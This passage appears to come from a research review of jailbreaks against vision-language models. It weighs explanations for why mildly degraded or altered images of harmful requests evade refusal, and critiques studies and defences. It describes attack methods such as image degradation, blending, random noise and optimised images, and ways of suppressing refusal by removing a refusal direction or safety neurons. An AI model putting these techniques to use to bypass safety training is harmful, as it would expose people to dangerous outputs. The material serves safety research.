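Song and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that refusal depends on shallow layers. The strongest support in VLMs comes from Wanying Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*. They looked for the attention heads (parallel units that carry out attention within each layer) whose removal most changed the model's final hidden states on 100 harmful inputs it had refused. They then excluded heads that mattered equally on 100 harmless inputs. Most of the remaining heads were in shallow layers. Removing just five of the remaining heads made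 LLaVA-1.5 comply with 59% of the requests it had refused, and MiniGPT-v2 with 67%.

In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs separated clearly only in the middle layers, around layer 15. Wanying Wang and colleagues conclude that the safety check in these models may run before the input's meaning is fully processed. The timing account depends on this mismatch, but here it appeared in inputs that had not been degraded. If the check always runs too early, sharp images should get past it too. The timing account therefore also has to assume that the meaning of sharp text is processed unusually early.

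Removing a head shows that refusal depends on it, but not that the decision is made there. An early head might only pass on information that later layers use to decide. Other studies place the important layers further in:

- Shen Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, examined Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They measured how similar the hidden states of two harmless texts were, compared with those of a harmless and a harmful text. The difference appeared around layer 9 and was largest near layer 20.
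- *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) intervened at different depths to suppress harmful replies. On LLaVA-OneVision, the ASR was lowest with interventions in layers 16–24 (21.7%, against 26.8% in early layers and 23.8% in late ones). On Qwen2.5-VL, layers 10–18 worked best, but the advantage over early layers was only 0.6 points.

These results don't rule out an early check, since the best place to repair refusal may not be where it fails. But they make it less likely that the check ends in the first few layers. If refusal can still develop between layers 9 and 20, a short delay in reading the image would not necessarily prevent it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* similarly found that, in a text-only model, the change that accompanies refusal was still growing at layer 18.

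*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, the layers where safe and unsafe inputs were easiest to tell apart were not the layers where intervening gave the most control over refusal. Probes alone may therefore not show where the safety check happens.

Evidence for the delay itself is also thin outside the probe experiment. Song and colleagues cite *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) for the idea that meaning emerges later in degraded images. Xing and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts hidden states at intermediate layers into words. In their example, where LLaVA-1.5 answers a question about a germinating plant, relevant words first appeared at layers 7 to 9 for both the original and the noisy image. This example gives no sign of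 a delay, though one harmless photograph can't show how models process degraded text.

### Padding and other attempts to measure load

A sharp image is larger than a low-resolution one, so it produces more tokens. Models might refuse sharp images more often simply because of the extra tokens. Song and colleagues tested this by adding blank space to degraded images until they matched the size of the sharp ones.

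| | Degraded | Degraded and padded | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, total tokens | 95,071 | 985,199 | 984,429 |
| Doubao, ASR | 47.1% | 42.1% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, total tokens | 113,538 | 905,467 | 905,466 |
| Qwen3-VL, ASR | 67.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% |

Padding the images with blank space barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), so the total number of tokens doesn't explain the effect. But padding adds no tokens to the letters themselves, so the number of tokens covering the text could still matter. If Doubao's totals cover all 770 requests, each degraded image produced about 123 tokens, and padding added more than 1,100 that contained no text. Another experiment partly addresses this possibility, because the most effective of the other alterations damaged the lettering without shrinking the image and still raised the ASR to about the same level as low resolution did.

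Song and colleagues conclude that difficulty decoding the content must be responsible. But padding rules out only one alternative explanation. It doesn't measure how much work the model is doing, and degraded and sharp text still differ in other ways, including how closely each resembles the safety data.

The models' transcription scores are the closest available measure of reading difficulty, but they don't always track the attack success rate (ASR). They do for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ASR was practically zero once it transcribed more than 99% of characters correctly. But Qwen3-VL-32B had an ASR of 62.7% at the second-sharpest resolution and 46.4% at the sharpest, even though it transcribed 99.6% and 99.8% of characters correctly. The 16-point gap is about 6.5 standard errors. The hypothesis could still hold if accurate reading can impose a heavy load on a model, as it can on people, but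 testing that would require a separate measure of load.

Hard-to-read images may draw attention away from the safety check. Xing and colleagues found that as images became more degraded, LLaVA-1.5 concentrated its attention more tightly on parts of the image, which they took to be the parts relevant to the question. This would fit with deciphering taking more attention, but they compared only regions within the image and used harmless science questions, so their results don't show that a safety check lost attention.

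Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StructBreak*, compared attention to the image with attention to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When harmful requests came in complex diagrams, attention to the system prompt fell almost to zero, and the image received up to about six times as much attention as the prompt. But images often have many more tokens than system prompts, and if attention were spread evenly, a 600-token image would also receive six times as much as a 100-token prompt. Models also learn to refuse through training, so a refusal need not depend on the system prompt. Luo and colleagues did not test whether restoring the lost attention brought refusals back, so their evidence is only correlational.

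Another way to test this view is to check whether degraded images also hurt performance on other demanding tasks. Xing and colleagues tested models on mathematical questions about images. Across five kinds of degradation, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score fell by an average of 4.6 points, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by 1.1. The fall could reflect overload, but the model could equally have misread numbers and labels.

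Models can also treat text in images differently from typed text even when they can read it easily. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) studied cases where a supplied passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. The models could transcribe the passage almost completely from an image, but used it differently from when it was typed. The study attributes this to how models combine images and text, not to poor reading. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) keeps the request fixed and reports that refusal is affected by whether an image is attached and by irrelevant properties of the image. Neither study tests degraded harmful requests, but both show why a change in behaviour isn't enough to demonstrate overload.

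### What the t-SNE plot can show

Song and colleagues also claim to have refuted the out-of-distribution explanation. They plotted hidden states from Qwen3-VL-32B for images at different resolutions. Illegible images formed separate clusters, while degraded but readable images mixed with sharp ones. They infer that the model processes the readable images as normal input, so its failure to refuse them must come from overload.

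The plot uses t-SNE, a method that arranges vectors with thousands of numbers as points on a flat page. For each vector **x**ᵢ, it first converts distances into the probability that another vector **x**ⱼ is its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The method chooses σᵢ separately for each vector so that all vectors have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities match the originals as closely as possible. The resulting map shows which vectors are near each other, but its distances are not to scale.

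Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible plots unchanged, because the constant cancels in the fraction above. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within two groups and 9 between them, so that points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, which makes points in different groups only 0.4% further apart than points in the same group. Both datasets can still produce the same plot of two neat clusters.

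Overlap in a t-SNE plot can also mislead. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from all the others, and found that in practice it often puts distant outliers inside the main clusters. A degraded image's hidden state could therefore be far from those of sharp images but appear among them in the plot.

Even a perfectly accurate plot would not refute the coverage view. Under that view, mildly altered images are close to the pretraining data, so they should overlap with legible ones. The plot contains no examples from the model's safety training, so it can't show whether degraded images are far from those examples.

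A true overlap between the hidden states of sharp and degraded images would still count somewhat against the coverage view, because if sharp images are close to the safety data, degraded images should be too. But it would also count against the overload view. The model behaves differently on the two kinds of image, so their hidden states must differ in some way that matters, and Song and colleagues' own probes found such a difference in the shallow layers. t-SNE can easily lose a difference along a few directions when it reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

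Luo and colleagues got the opposite result with the same method. Their harmful diagrams formed an isolated cluster, which they describe as out of distribution, but they also attribute the failure to cognitive overload. If the hypothesis is compatible with both overlap and separation, a t-SNE plot is at best a weak test of it.

### Transcribing before answering

If deciphering an image competes with checking it for harm, doing them one after the other should restore refusals. Song and colleagues therefore instructed models to transcribe the text in the image, judge whether the transcript was harmful, and then answer or refuse. On degraded images, the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL fell from 67.4% to 4%.

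The models achieved this while still answering harmless questions. On 300 such questions about documents, three models made no false refusals, and their answers improved. On a text-similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.387 to 0.550. With no false refusals in 300 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ordinary document questions are also an easy test, because models are more likely to wrongly refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous.

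The size of the improvement suggests that the instruction does more than relieve overload. If it only removed the effect of degradation, Qwen3-VL's ASR should return to about 35%, its rate for sharp images, which would explain 32 points of the fall but not the other 31. An obvious explanation for the rest is that the instruction tells the model to look for harm and refuse it, while the ordinary instruction only asked for an answer. Song and colleagues didn't test the steps separately, so their results can't separate the effect of transcription from that of the order to refuse.

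Transcription also turns the request into text, the form in which models have had the most safety training, so the coverage view predicts that transcription helps whether or not the image was hard to read. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* gives a possible mechanism. In the ten models it studied, refusal depended mainly on a small group of about 88 neurons associated with text safety. Disabling them was the only intervention that substantially reduced refusal in every model. Safety information from images was spread much more widely.

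For comparison, Shen Li and colleagues tested a similar defence, ECSO, on harmful pictures that had not been made harder to read. ECSO converts the image into a written description. The researchers measured how often each model refused harmful inputs and how often it wrongly refused 400 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful refused, no defence | Harmful refused, ECSO | Harmless refused, no defence | Harmless refused, ECSO |
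|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.8% | 68.9% | 0.25% | 9.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% | 51.2% | 0.5% | 11.75% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% | 37.3% | 0% | 14.5% |

Converting the images to text raised refusals by 30 to 44 points even though the images weren't degraded. It also caused many more false refusals than Song and colleagues found. The harmful content here was in the pictures, so the defence needed a description and not just a transcript, but the result shows that this kind of defence can work even when the images aren't hard to read.

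In a second experiment, without transcription, Shen Li and colleagues found that the layers of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision that distinguished harmful from harmless text showed no clear difference when the harm was in a picture. They then trained small additions to the model's input, using 400 harmful examples paired with refusals and 600 harmless ones. With these additions, the same layers responded to harmful pictures, and the refusal rate rose from 24.8% to more than 80%. One version worked by slightly altering the image, which almost certainly didn't make it easier to read. In this model, the main problem with clean pictures therefore seems to have been a weak connection between image processing and the refusals learned from text. Degraded writing may add a separate problem, but the transcription defence would help with either.

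## The view that altered images move the model's internal state away from refusal

Shen Li and colleagues got Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to refuse harmful pictures by changing the hidden states in its language layers, without making the pictures easier to read. This result fits a geometric account of these jailbreaks, in which a model refuses when its hidden state lies in a certain region or far enough along a certain direction. An image would then be able to push the state out of that region even when the request is legible and the picture shows nothing harmful.

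The internal-state account describes what happens inside the model, while the coverage view addresses why refusal is fragile, so both could be true. The internal-state account's own predictions are that moving the hidden state back will restore refusals and that a mildly altered image will move the state further from refusal than an unaltered one. Researchers have good evidence for the first prediction and very little for the second.

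### The refusal direction

The idea comes from research on text-only models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When they removed one direction from the hidden states at every layer and position, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

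Researchers find such a direction by subtracting one average from another. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this at each layer with prompts that a model refused and prompts that it did not:

**r** = mean of **h** over refused prompts − mean of **h** over answered prompts

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. A model refuses two prompts with hidden states (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6), and answers two with (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives **r** = (3, 4). Dividing **r** by its length, 5, gives the unit vector **r̂** = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product **h** · **r̂** gives the position of any hidden state **h** along the refusal direction. The refused prompts average 7.8 and the answered ones 2.8, so a natural boundary is halfway between them, at 5.3.

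Now take a typed harmful request with the hidden state (5, 5). Its position is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the model refuses. Attaching an image changes the state to (6, −2), whose position is only 2, and the model answers. The image has caused a shift of (1, −7), which has two parts:

- The part along the refusal direction is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 7 = −5 units, or (−3, −4) as a vector.
- The rest, (4, −3), is perpendicular to the refusal direction and may carry information about the picture.

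Subtracting only the first part gives (6, −2) − (−3, −4) = (9, 2), which leaves the other part of the shift in place. The position is 7 again, so the model should refuse.

A single refusal direction is a useful approximation, but removing it may leave other parts of the refusal mechanism in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises later work that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for eleven sets of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear questions. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

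### Subtracting the shift

Three studies have measured the shift that an image causes and tried to reverse it. The earliest, *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), paired 1,110 harmful typed requests with harmless photographs that the model didn't need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of the requests without a photograph and 61.5% with one. A blank image raised the rate almost as much, to 56.9%.

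For each request, Liu and colleagues measured how a meaningless image shifted the model's hidden states from their text-only positions. When they subtracted this entire shift at every layer, the rate of unsafe responses to requests with photographs fell to 3.2%. One of their printed formulas has the sign reversed and would push the states further from the text-only positions. This is probably a misprint, because their plots show the corrected states moving towards those positions.

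Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, removed only part of the shift. They replaced each image with a written caption to get a text version with similar content. They then calculated a safety direction, the mean hidden state for harmless text inputs minus the mean for harmful ones. The shift from text to image aligned closely with this direction for harmful inputs that the model answered (cosine similarity above 0.7) and much less for those it refused (below 0.2).

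Zou and colleagues subtracted the component along the safety direction, as in the two-number example. With harmful keywords written in the images, this lowered the ASR by 27 to 30 percentage points on all five models tested. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it fell from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% for typed requests. All these rates are probably too high, because they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful.

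Zhihua Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, defined the direction by the model's behaviour. They used only harmful inputs with images and subtracted the mean hidden state of those the model refused from the mean of those it answered. With **d** for the resulting unit vector, *x* for the full input and *x′* for the same input without its image, the jailbreak-related shift is

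s = [**h**(x) − **h**(x′)] · **d**

If s is more than a fifth of the length of the whole shift, their method subtracts s**d** from the hidden state just before the reply begins, which returns the state's position along **d** to its text-only value. They compared the method with the two earlier corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using images that combined a picture with written keywords. The first three columns give ASRs, and the last gives accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of harmless school science questions.

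| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam-2K | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% | 64.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 74.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 45.2% |
| Zou and colleagues | 72.9% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 64.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | 12.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 64.0% |

The two earlier corrections left far more attacks successful than the new one did, but the comparison was run by the researchers who proposed the new method, and they had less reason to tune the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues had also tested their correction with harmless photographs, whereas HADES pairs its 750 harmful requests with images that carry harmful content of their own. A blank image can't reproduce the shift caused by that content, so subtracting the blank image's shift leaves some of the harmful image's shift in place. Both earlier corrections worked far better on ShareGPT4V, another of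 the models tested, where they cut the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 73.1% to 12.3% and 16.6%.

Two controls provide the best evidence that the direction matters. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the ASR on HADES practically unchanged, at 84.2%. Zhihua Wei and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of refused requests along **d**, and between 68% and 80% of the refusals became harmful answers. The same push along a random direction changed at most 1.6% of them. The inputs stayed the same, so the position of the hidden state must have caused the change in behaviour.

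The test against an attacker who knows about the correction is less convincing. Images optimised to defeat the correction succeeded on at most 14% of 100 requests. But images optimised against the unprotected model succeeded on 79%, less than the 84.9% for ordinary HADES images, so the optimisation may have been weak.

The correction also helped on newer models, which had a lower ASR to begin with. On HADES, it reduced the ASR from 11.1% to 2.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

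### Whether the models still recognised harm

The three studies differ on whether the model recognizes harmful requests. Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Their plots show that inputs with and without images occupy separate regions, but not whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones within either region.

Zou and colleagues concluded that images make harmful requests look safe to the model. Linear probes on the middle layers separated harmful from harmless text inputs with about 90% accuracy. Probes trained and tested on inputs with images reached only about 65%. Applied to inputs with images, the text-trained probes labelled about 70% of the harmful ones safe.

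Zhihua Wei and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the models detect harm but fail to refuse. Their probes of the middle and deep layers sorted inputs almost perfectly into harmless, refused and jailbroken. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings.

The two studies used different requests, which may explain much of the conflict. Zhihua Wei and colleagues argue that earlier work relied on requests whose harm was only in the picture. They made the text of their own requests openly harmful, so their models could recognise the harm from the words alone. That result doesn't show that a model recognises harm it has to read from an altered image, which is the usual setting for the weak-OOD effect.

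Their evidence for recognition has other weaknesses. The harmless inputs came from a general instruction dataset and the harmful ones from two jailbreak collections, so the probes could have relied on differences in subject or picture style. Their keyword search for warnings also counted ordinary phrases such as "please note that", which can appear in a harmful answer that doesn't acknowledge the harm.

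Zou and colleagues' safety direction is also ambiguous. They took it from the last token of the input, where Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal information in text-only models. Since models tend to refuse harmful text and answer harmless text, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text probably mixes harmfulness with refusal. A shift towards "safe" could therefore mean that the model no longer represents the input as harmful, or only that it is no longer about to refuse.

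### What the shift does as alteration gets stronger

A shift caused by merely adding an image can't explain why jailbreak success peaks when the image is mildly altered. In the two-number example, suppose every image moved the state from 7 to 2, whether it was clean, creased or illegible. The model would refuse none of the requests, and success could only fall as they became harder to read. For success to rise, the state must depend on how altered the image is. A clean image might leave it at 6, just inside the refusal region, and a mildly altered one might lower it to 4.

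None of the three studies found this pattern. Zou and colleagues compared related pictures with blank ones but didn't test different degrees of alteration. Liu and colleagues tested original photographs, noisy photographs and blank images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise lowered the unsafe rate on their main set from 61.5% to 57.2%. On a second set of 330 requests, noise raised the rate on all three models, but by no more than about 1.5 standard errors.

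Only Zhihua Wei and colleagues varied the strength of the alteration in steps. They added four levels of noise to harmful pictures, with the strongest level leaving only noise, and measured the jailbreak-related shift at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both the shift and the attack success rate fell as the noise increased, with no peak. This is weak evidence against a peak in general, because LLaVA-1.5 already answered 77.3% of these requests with the clean picture, which left few refusals for mild noise to remove.

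Clear harmful pictures moved the model's internal state furthest. If unfamiliarity drove the shift, noisy pictures should have moved it further than clear ones. In a separate comparison with five pictures per request, those more closely related to the request also caused larger shifts and more jailbreaks. The content of an image therefore matters a good deal, although even a blank image has some effect.

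Zhou and colleagues examined hidden states when images were rearranged, an alteration that does produce a peak. They rearranged the images in harmful inputs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had refused, then plotted the final-token states from three middle layers. The states for the rearranged inputs separated from those for the refused originals, as the geometric account predicts. But they caution that a two-dimensional plot distorts distances, and they draw no conclusion about the order of the strengths. They also didn't move the states back to see whether refusals returned, so the evidence for a causal direction comes from different experiments than the evidence for a peak.

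### Uncertainty about harm

In a related account, Jeong, Bae and colleagues (*Playing the Fool*, CVPR 2025) argued that unfamiliar inputs make a model more uncertain about whether a request is harmful, and therefore less likely to refuse. They introduced the image-blending method that Zhou and colleagues later tested at several strengths.

To measure uncertainty, Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-4V to rate how malicious each input was from 0 to 10, and then to rate its own uncertainty about that score. The averages for one category of harm were:

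| Image | Maliciousness | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Basic alterations, such as noise or rotation | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Blended with a picture of words | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Blended with a photograph | 6.7 | 7.1 |

Every alteration raised the uncertainty score, but the attack success rate (ASR) did not rise in proportion. Basic alterations more than quadrupled the uncertainty score but raised the ASR only slightly above the rate for unaltered images. Blending with a photograph produced the same maliciousness score as basic alterations and a somewhat higher uncertainty score, but a much higher ASR. Uncertainty of this kind is evidently not enough to defeat refusal, unless there is a threshold between uncertainty scores of 5.4 and 6.2.

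The ratings are also a poor measure of the model's internal uncertainty. GPT-4V wrote them when asked, and the instructions included a sample answer with 7 for maliciousness and 8 for uncertainty. If the model was unsure how to rate an altered image, the sample may have pulled its scores towards those values. The drop in maliciousness also suggests that the model recognised less harm, not just that it was less confident.

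Jeong and colleagues found that uncertainty was associated with success, but they didn't show that one caused the other. They didn't change the model's uncertainty while keeping the image fixed, and they didn't report uncertainty at each strength of blending. Their attack also had many chances to succeed, because they generated replies to 45 blended images for each request and scored the most harmful reply. This gave an ASR of 63% on GPT-4V in the category above. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 2% per try would be enough to produce that figure.

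The account needs one more assumption, because uncertainty could just as well make a model more cautious. Let *p* be the model's estimate that a request is harmful, C_h the cost of answering a harmful request and C_r the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

p > C_r / (C_h + C_r)

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, a model should refuse whenever its estimated probability of harm is above 10%, so it should still refuse if its estimate falls from 98% to 60%. For uncertainty to cause jailbreaks, safety training must have taught the model to refuse only when it is fairly sure of the harm. Training against over-refusal could have that effect, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test this.

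### Random changes as a defence

Small random changes to an image can also protect a model against images that an attacker has optimised by adjusting many pixels together until the model complies. The changes disrupt the precise pattern that this kind of attack depends on. This protection need not contradict the weak-OOD effect, because ordinary harmful images have no such pattern for random changes to disrupt.

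A little calculus shows how the same change can have opposite effects. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to image *x*, and add independent random noise **η** with mean 0 and variance σ² to each pixel. For small noise, the average probability becomes

E[f(x + **η**)] ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The noise is as likely to push a pixel up as down, so the first-order effects cancel and only the curvature of f matters. An optimised image sits near a peak of f, where the curvature is negative, so noise lowers the average value of f. Noise raises the average for a harmful image that the model reliably refuses, because that image sits near a low point, where the curvature is positive.

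Suppose, using invented numbers, that an optimised image succeeds 80% of the time but only 20% after a small step in any direction. Random noise would then cut its success rate to about 20%. If an ordinary harmful image succeeds 5% of the time and 15% after a small step, the same noise would triple its success rate. Not every refused image lies at a low point, however. Where f is nearly flat, random changes should have little effect, as in the experiments where mild alteration barely changed the ASR.

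Wang, Zuo and colleagues' study of noisy safety training found effects from both random noise and optimised changes. Adding random noise to ordinary images made them more effective at jailbreaking the original InternVL2. On the noise-trained version, a defence that turns optimised changes into something close to random noise cut their success rate by more than half. The remaining rate was almost exactly that for random noise and slightly above that for clean images. The defence removed the advantage of optimisation but not the smaller effect of noise. It also rebuilt the images, so this isn't a pure test of random changes.

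Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's replies to clean harmful images with its replies to mildly altered copies, and found that noise, compression and small shifts in position turned some refusals into answers. But they describe counting only changes in the attacker's favour. GPT-4.1's replies can vary from one run to the next, so even with an unchanged image, some refusals would become answers and some answers would become refusals. Without a count of answers that became refusals, the comparison shows that random changes to an image can undo individual refusals, but not that they raise the overall success rate.

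## Where the explanations disagree and which experiments would separate them

Several accounts of the weak-OOD effect could be true of the same model. The two-factor account describes the failure, in which the model refuses less often but still understands the request. The other three concern its cause. Safety training may have left out images of that kind, reading the image may delay or crowd out the check for harm, or the image may move the hidden state out of the region where the model refuses. A gap in training or an overloaded check could easily cause that shift in the hidden state.

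The explanations conflict only where they predict different results from the same experiment. Most of the disagreement is about three questions whose answers should change which explanation a person believes.

### Is the harm recognised?

The right fix depends on why a model answers a harmful request in a mildly altered image. The model may have recognised the harm but failed to refuse, recognised it too late to affect its reply (as in the overload view), or been too unsure of the harm to refuse.

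Text-only models, at least, can still recognize harmful requests after they have completely stopped refusing them. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm signal at the end of each request hardly changed.

Such a signal can be hard to interpret in a VLM. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built 117 pairs of image and question in which a small change, such as a different traffic light beside a question about crossing, makes a safe combination unsafe. They asked three VLMs to judge each combination and calculated a linear score from the hidden state at the final position. At the layer where that position began to control the answer, the score predicted the model's own verdict with an AUC of 0.94 to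 0.995. Measured against the correct labels for the image pairs, its AUC levelled off at 0.75 to 0.82. The score reflected the model's mistakes as well as its correct judgements, so a similar probe on a jailbroken request might show only what the model had concluded, while information about the harm could still be present elsewhere in the model.

A harm signal in a model's hidden states also may not control its reply. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) tested a VLM on inputs that are harmful only in combination, and the VLM responded safely 76.2% of the time. The study found directions in the hidden states that identified these inputs, but the model still responded safely after the researchers removed those directions. Removing the direction calculated by the usual method, a difference of averages, had about as much effect as a random intervention. The study used 80 test cases, so it could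 have missed a modest effect. Still, finding a harm signal when a model processes an altered image wouldn't show that the signal normally leads to refusal.

A better test would adapt Jiachen Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm. In their text-only experiments, subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made models answer that the requests were harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Researchers could run both subtractions on clean harmful images in a VLM to see how losing each signal changes its answers, then compare both results with its answers on mildly altered images. They would have to record refusals to answer the question separately, since the earlier labelling tests on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 apparently counted them as errors.

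### Does the weakness follow the training or the difficulty?

Under the coverage view, refusal should depend on which kinds of image the safety data contained, while under the overload view it should depend on how hard the image is to read, whatever the data contained. It is hard to distinguish the two views using existing studies because most alterations make an image both less familiar and harder to read.

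One small result separates the two. Song and colleagues gave Doubao harmful requests in adversarial typography at full sharpness, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.8%, about the same as for ordinary sharp text. Unusual lettering alone apparently did little. But Zhou and colleagues found a 14-point rise on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with lettering that the model could mostly still use. The two studies used different models and lettering, and neither team could check how unusual its lettering was relative to the model's safety data.

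### Is moving the internal state enough?

Researchers can already change whether a model refuses without changing the request or the image. Zhihua Wei and colleagues turned most of a model's refusals into harmful answers by shifting its hidden states in one direction. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* set the text-safety neurons of ten VLMs to the values they usually take on harmless requests. Refusals of openly harmful requests fell by 43 points on average, with drops ranging from 8 to 87 points.

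Part of that fall may reflect a change in wording rather than fewer refusals. The study counted refusals both with a judge model and by matching stock refusal phrases, and in some models the neurons mainly controlled the phrases. In the most extreme case, the drop measured by the judge model was less than a tenth of the drop measured by phrase matching.

In a case study of a jailbroken text-only model, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) also restored a refusal by changing the strength of two concepts at layer 11, each at a single token.

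Irrelevant images can also change how often a model refuses requests that are typed and readable. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports the effect of attaching the same blank image to 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Refusal rates rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (16% to 13%). The blank image also lowered the attack success rate on harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, a blank image made unsafe replies far more common. An irrelevant image can therefore make refusals more or less frequent, depending on the model.

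On Qwen3-VL-8B, the refusal rate was 54% for the text alone and 86% with the largest blank image. Input length doesn't explain the increase, because padding the text with about as many tokens as the image produced left the rate at 54%.

So shifting the model's internal state is enough to change whether it refuses. It is still uncertain whether mildly altering an input causes a large enough shift of the right kind. To show that it does, researchers would have to measure the shift, reverse only that shift, and find that the model refuses again while still reading the input the same way.

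The experiments would also need to rule out a simpler explanation, because a strong enough push towards refusal will make a model refuse almost anything. After a convincing correction, the model should still respond to harmless altered images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) also warns that steering the text activations at late positions can outweigh the image's contribution. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) estimates the refusal direction once, from Qwen3-VL's responses to one set of questions about images, and applies it unchanged in other settings. This is a useful precaution because a direction that works only on the dataset it came from may be a quirk of that dataset.

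### What each account predicts

| Test | Two-factor account | Coverage view | Overload view | Internal-state view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally unfamiliar images that are easy to read | Success rises if refusal falls, whatever the cause | Refusal weakens | Refusal holds | Refusal weakens if the images move the hidden state away from it |
| Hard-to-read images of a kind included in safety training | Success rises if refusal falls before understanding does | Refusal holds while the request is readable | Refusal weakens | Refusal holds if training has corrected the hidden state |
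| Extra reasoning before the answer | Refusal returns if reasoning links it to the recognised harm | Refusal returns if the model restates the request in a familiar form | Refusal returns, mostly for hard-to-read images | Refusal returns if reasoning moves the hidden state back |
| Restoring clean-image hidden states at chosen layers | Restoring the refusal signal is enough | Refusal returns, with no particular deadline | Refusal returns only if the clean states arrive before the safety check ends | Restoring the position along the refusal direction is enough |
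| A model with no safety training | No rise in success | No rise in success | No rise in success | No rise in success |

The two-factor and internal-state columns contain many conditions because those accounts describe a stage in the failure without specifying its cause. The first two rows mainly separate the coverage explanation from the overload explanation. The deadline in the fourth row applies to the timing version of the overload explanation. There need not be a deadline if reading the input merely draws attention away from the safety check.

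No account predicts that attack success will rise in a model without safety training, since such a model has few refusals to lose. This case is still worth testing, because any rise would have to come from something else, such as extra tries or a lenient judge. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA-1.5 variants comes close to this test, and mild alteration mostly lowered the attack success rate on the standard variants. But these variants may have inherited some refusals from their language model, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a model with no safety training.

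### Assigning altered images to safety training at random

Researchers can get around the secrecy of developers' safety data by doing the safety training themselves and choosing its contents by lot:

1. Take an open VLM that has had no safety training, built on a language model that has had none either.
2. Choose eight ways of altering an image that leave its text readable, and measure how accurately the model transcribes harmless text in each.
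3. Draw four of the eight at random.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in clean images and in the four kinds drawn. Train it to answer harmless requests in the same kinds.
5. Test it on new harmful and harmless requests in all eight kinds.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new draws and new training runs.

The harmless examples must also exclude the four kinds left out, or the model may learn to always answer them. This apparently happened with location requests in Shayegani and colleagues' study.

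The coverage view predicts more refusals for the four kinds that training included than for the four it left out. The overload view predicts that refusals will follow the transcription scores from step 2, whether or not a kind was drawn for training. General strictness can't produce a gap between the included and excluded kinds, because a stricter model would refuse more on all eight.

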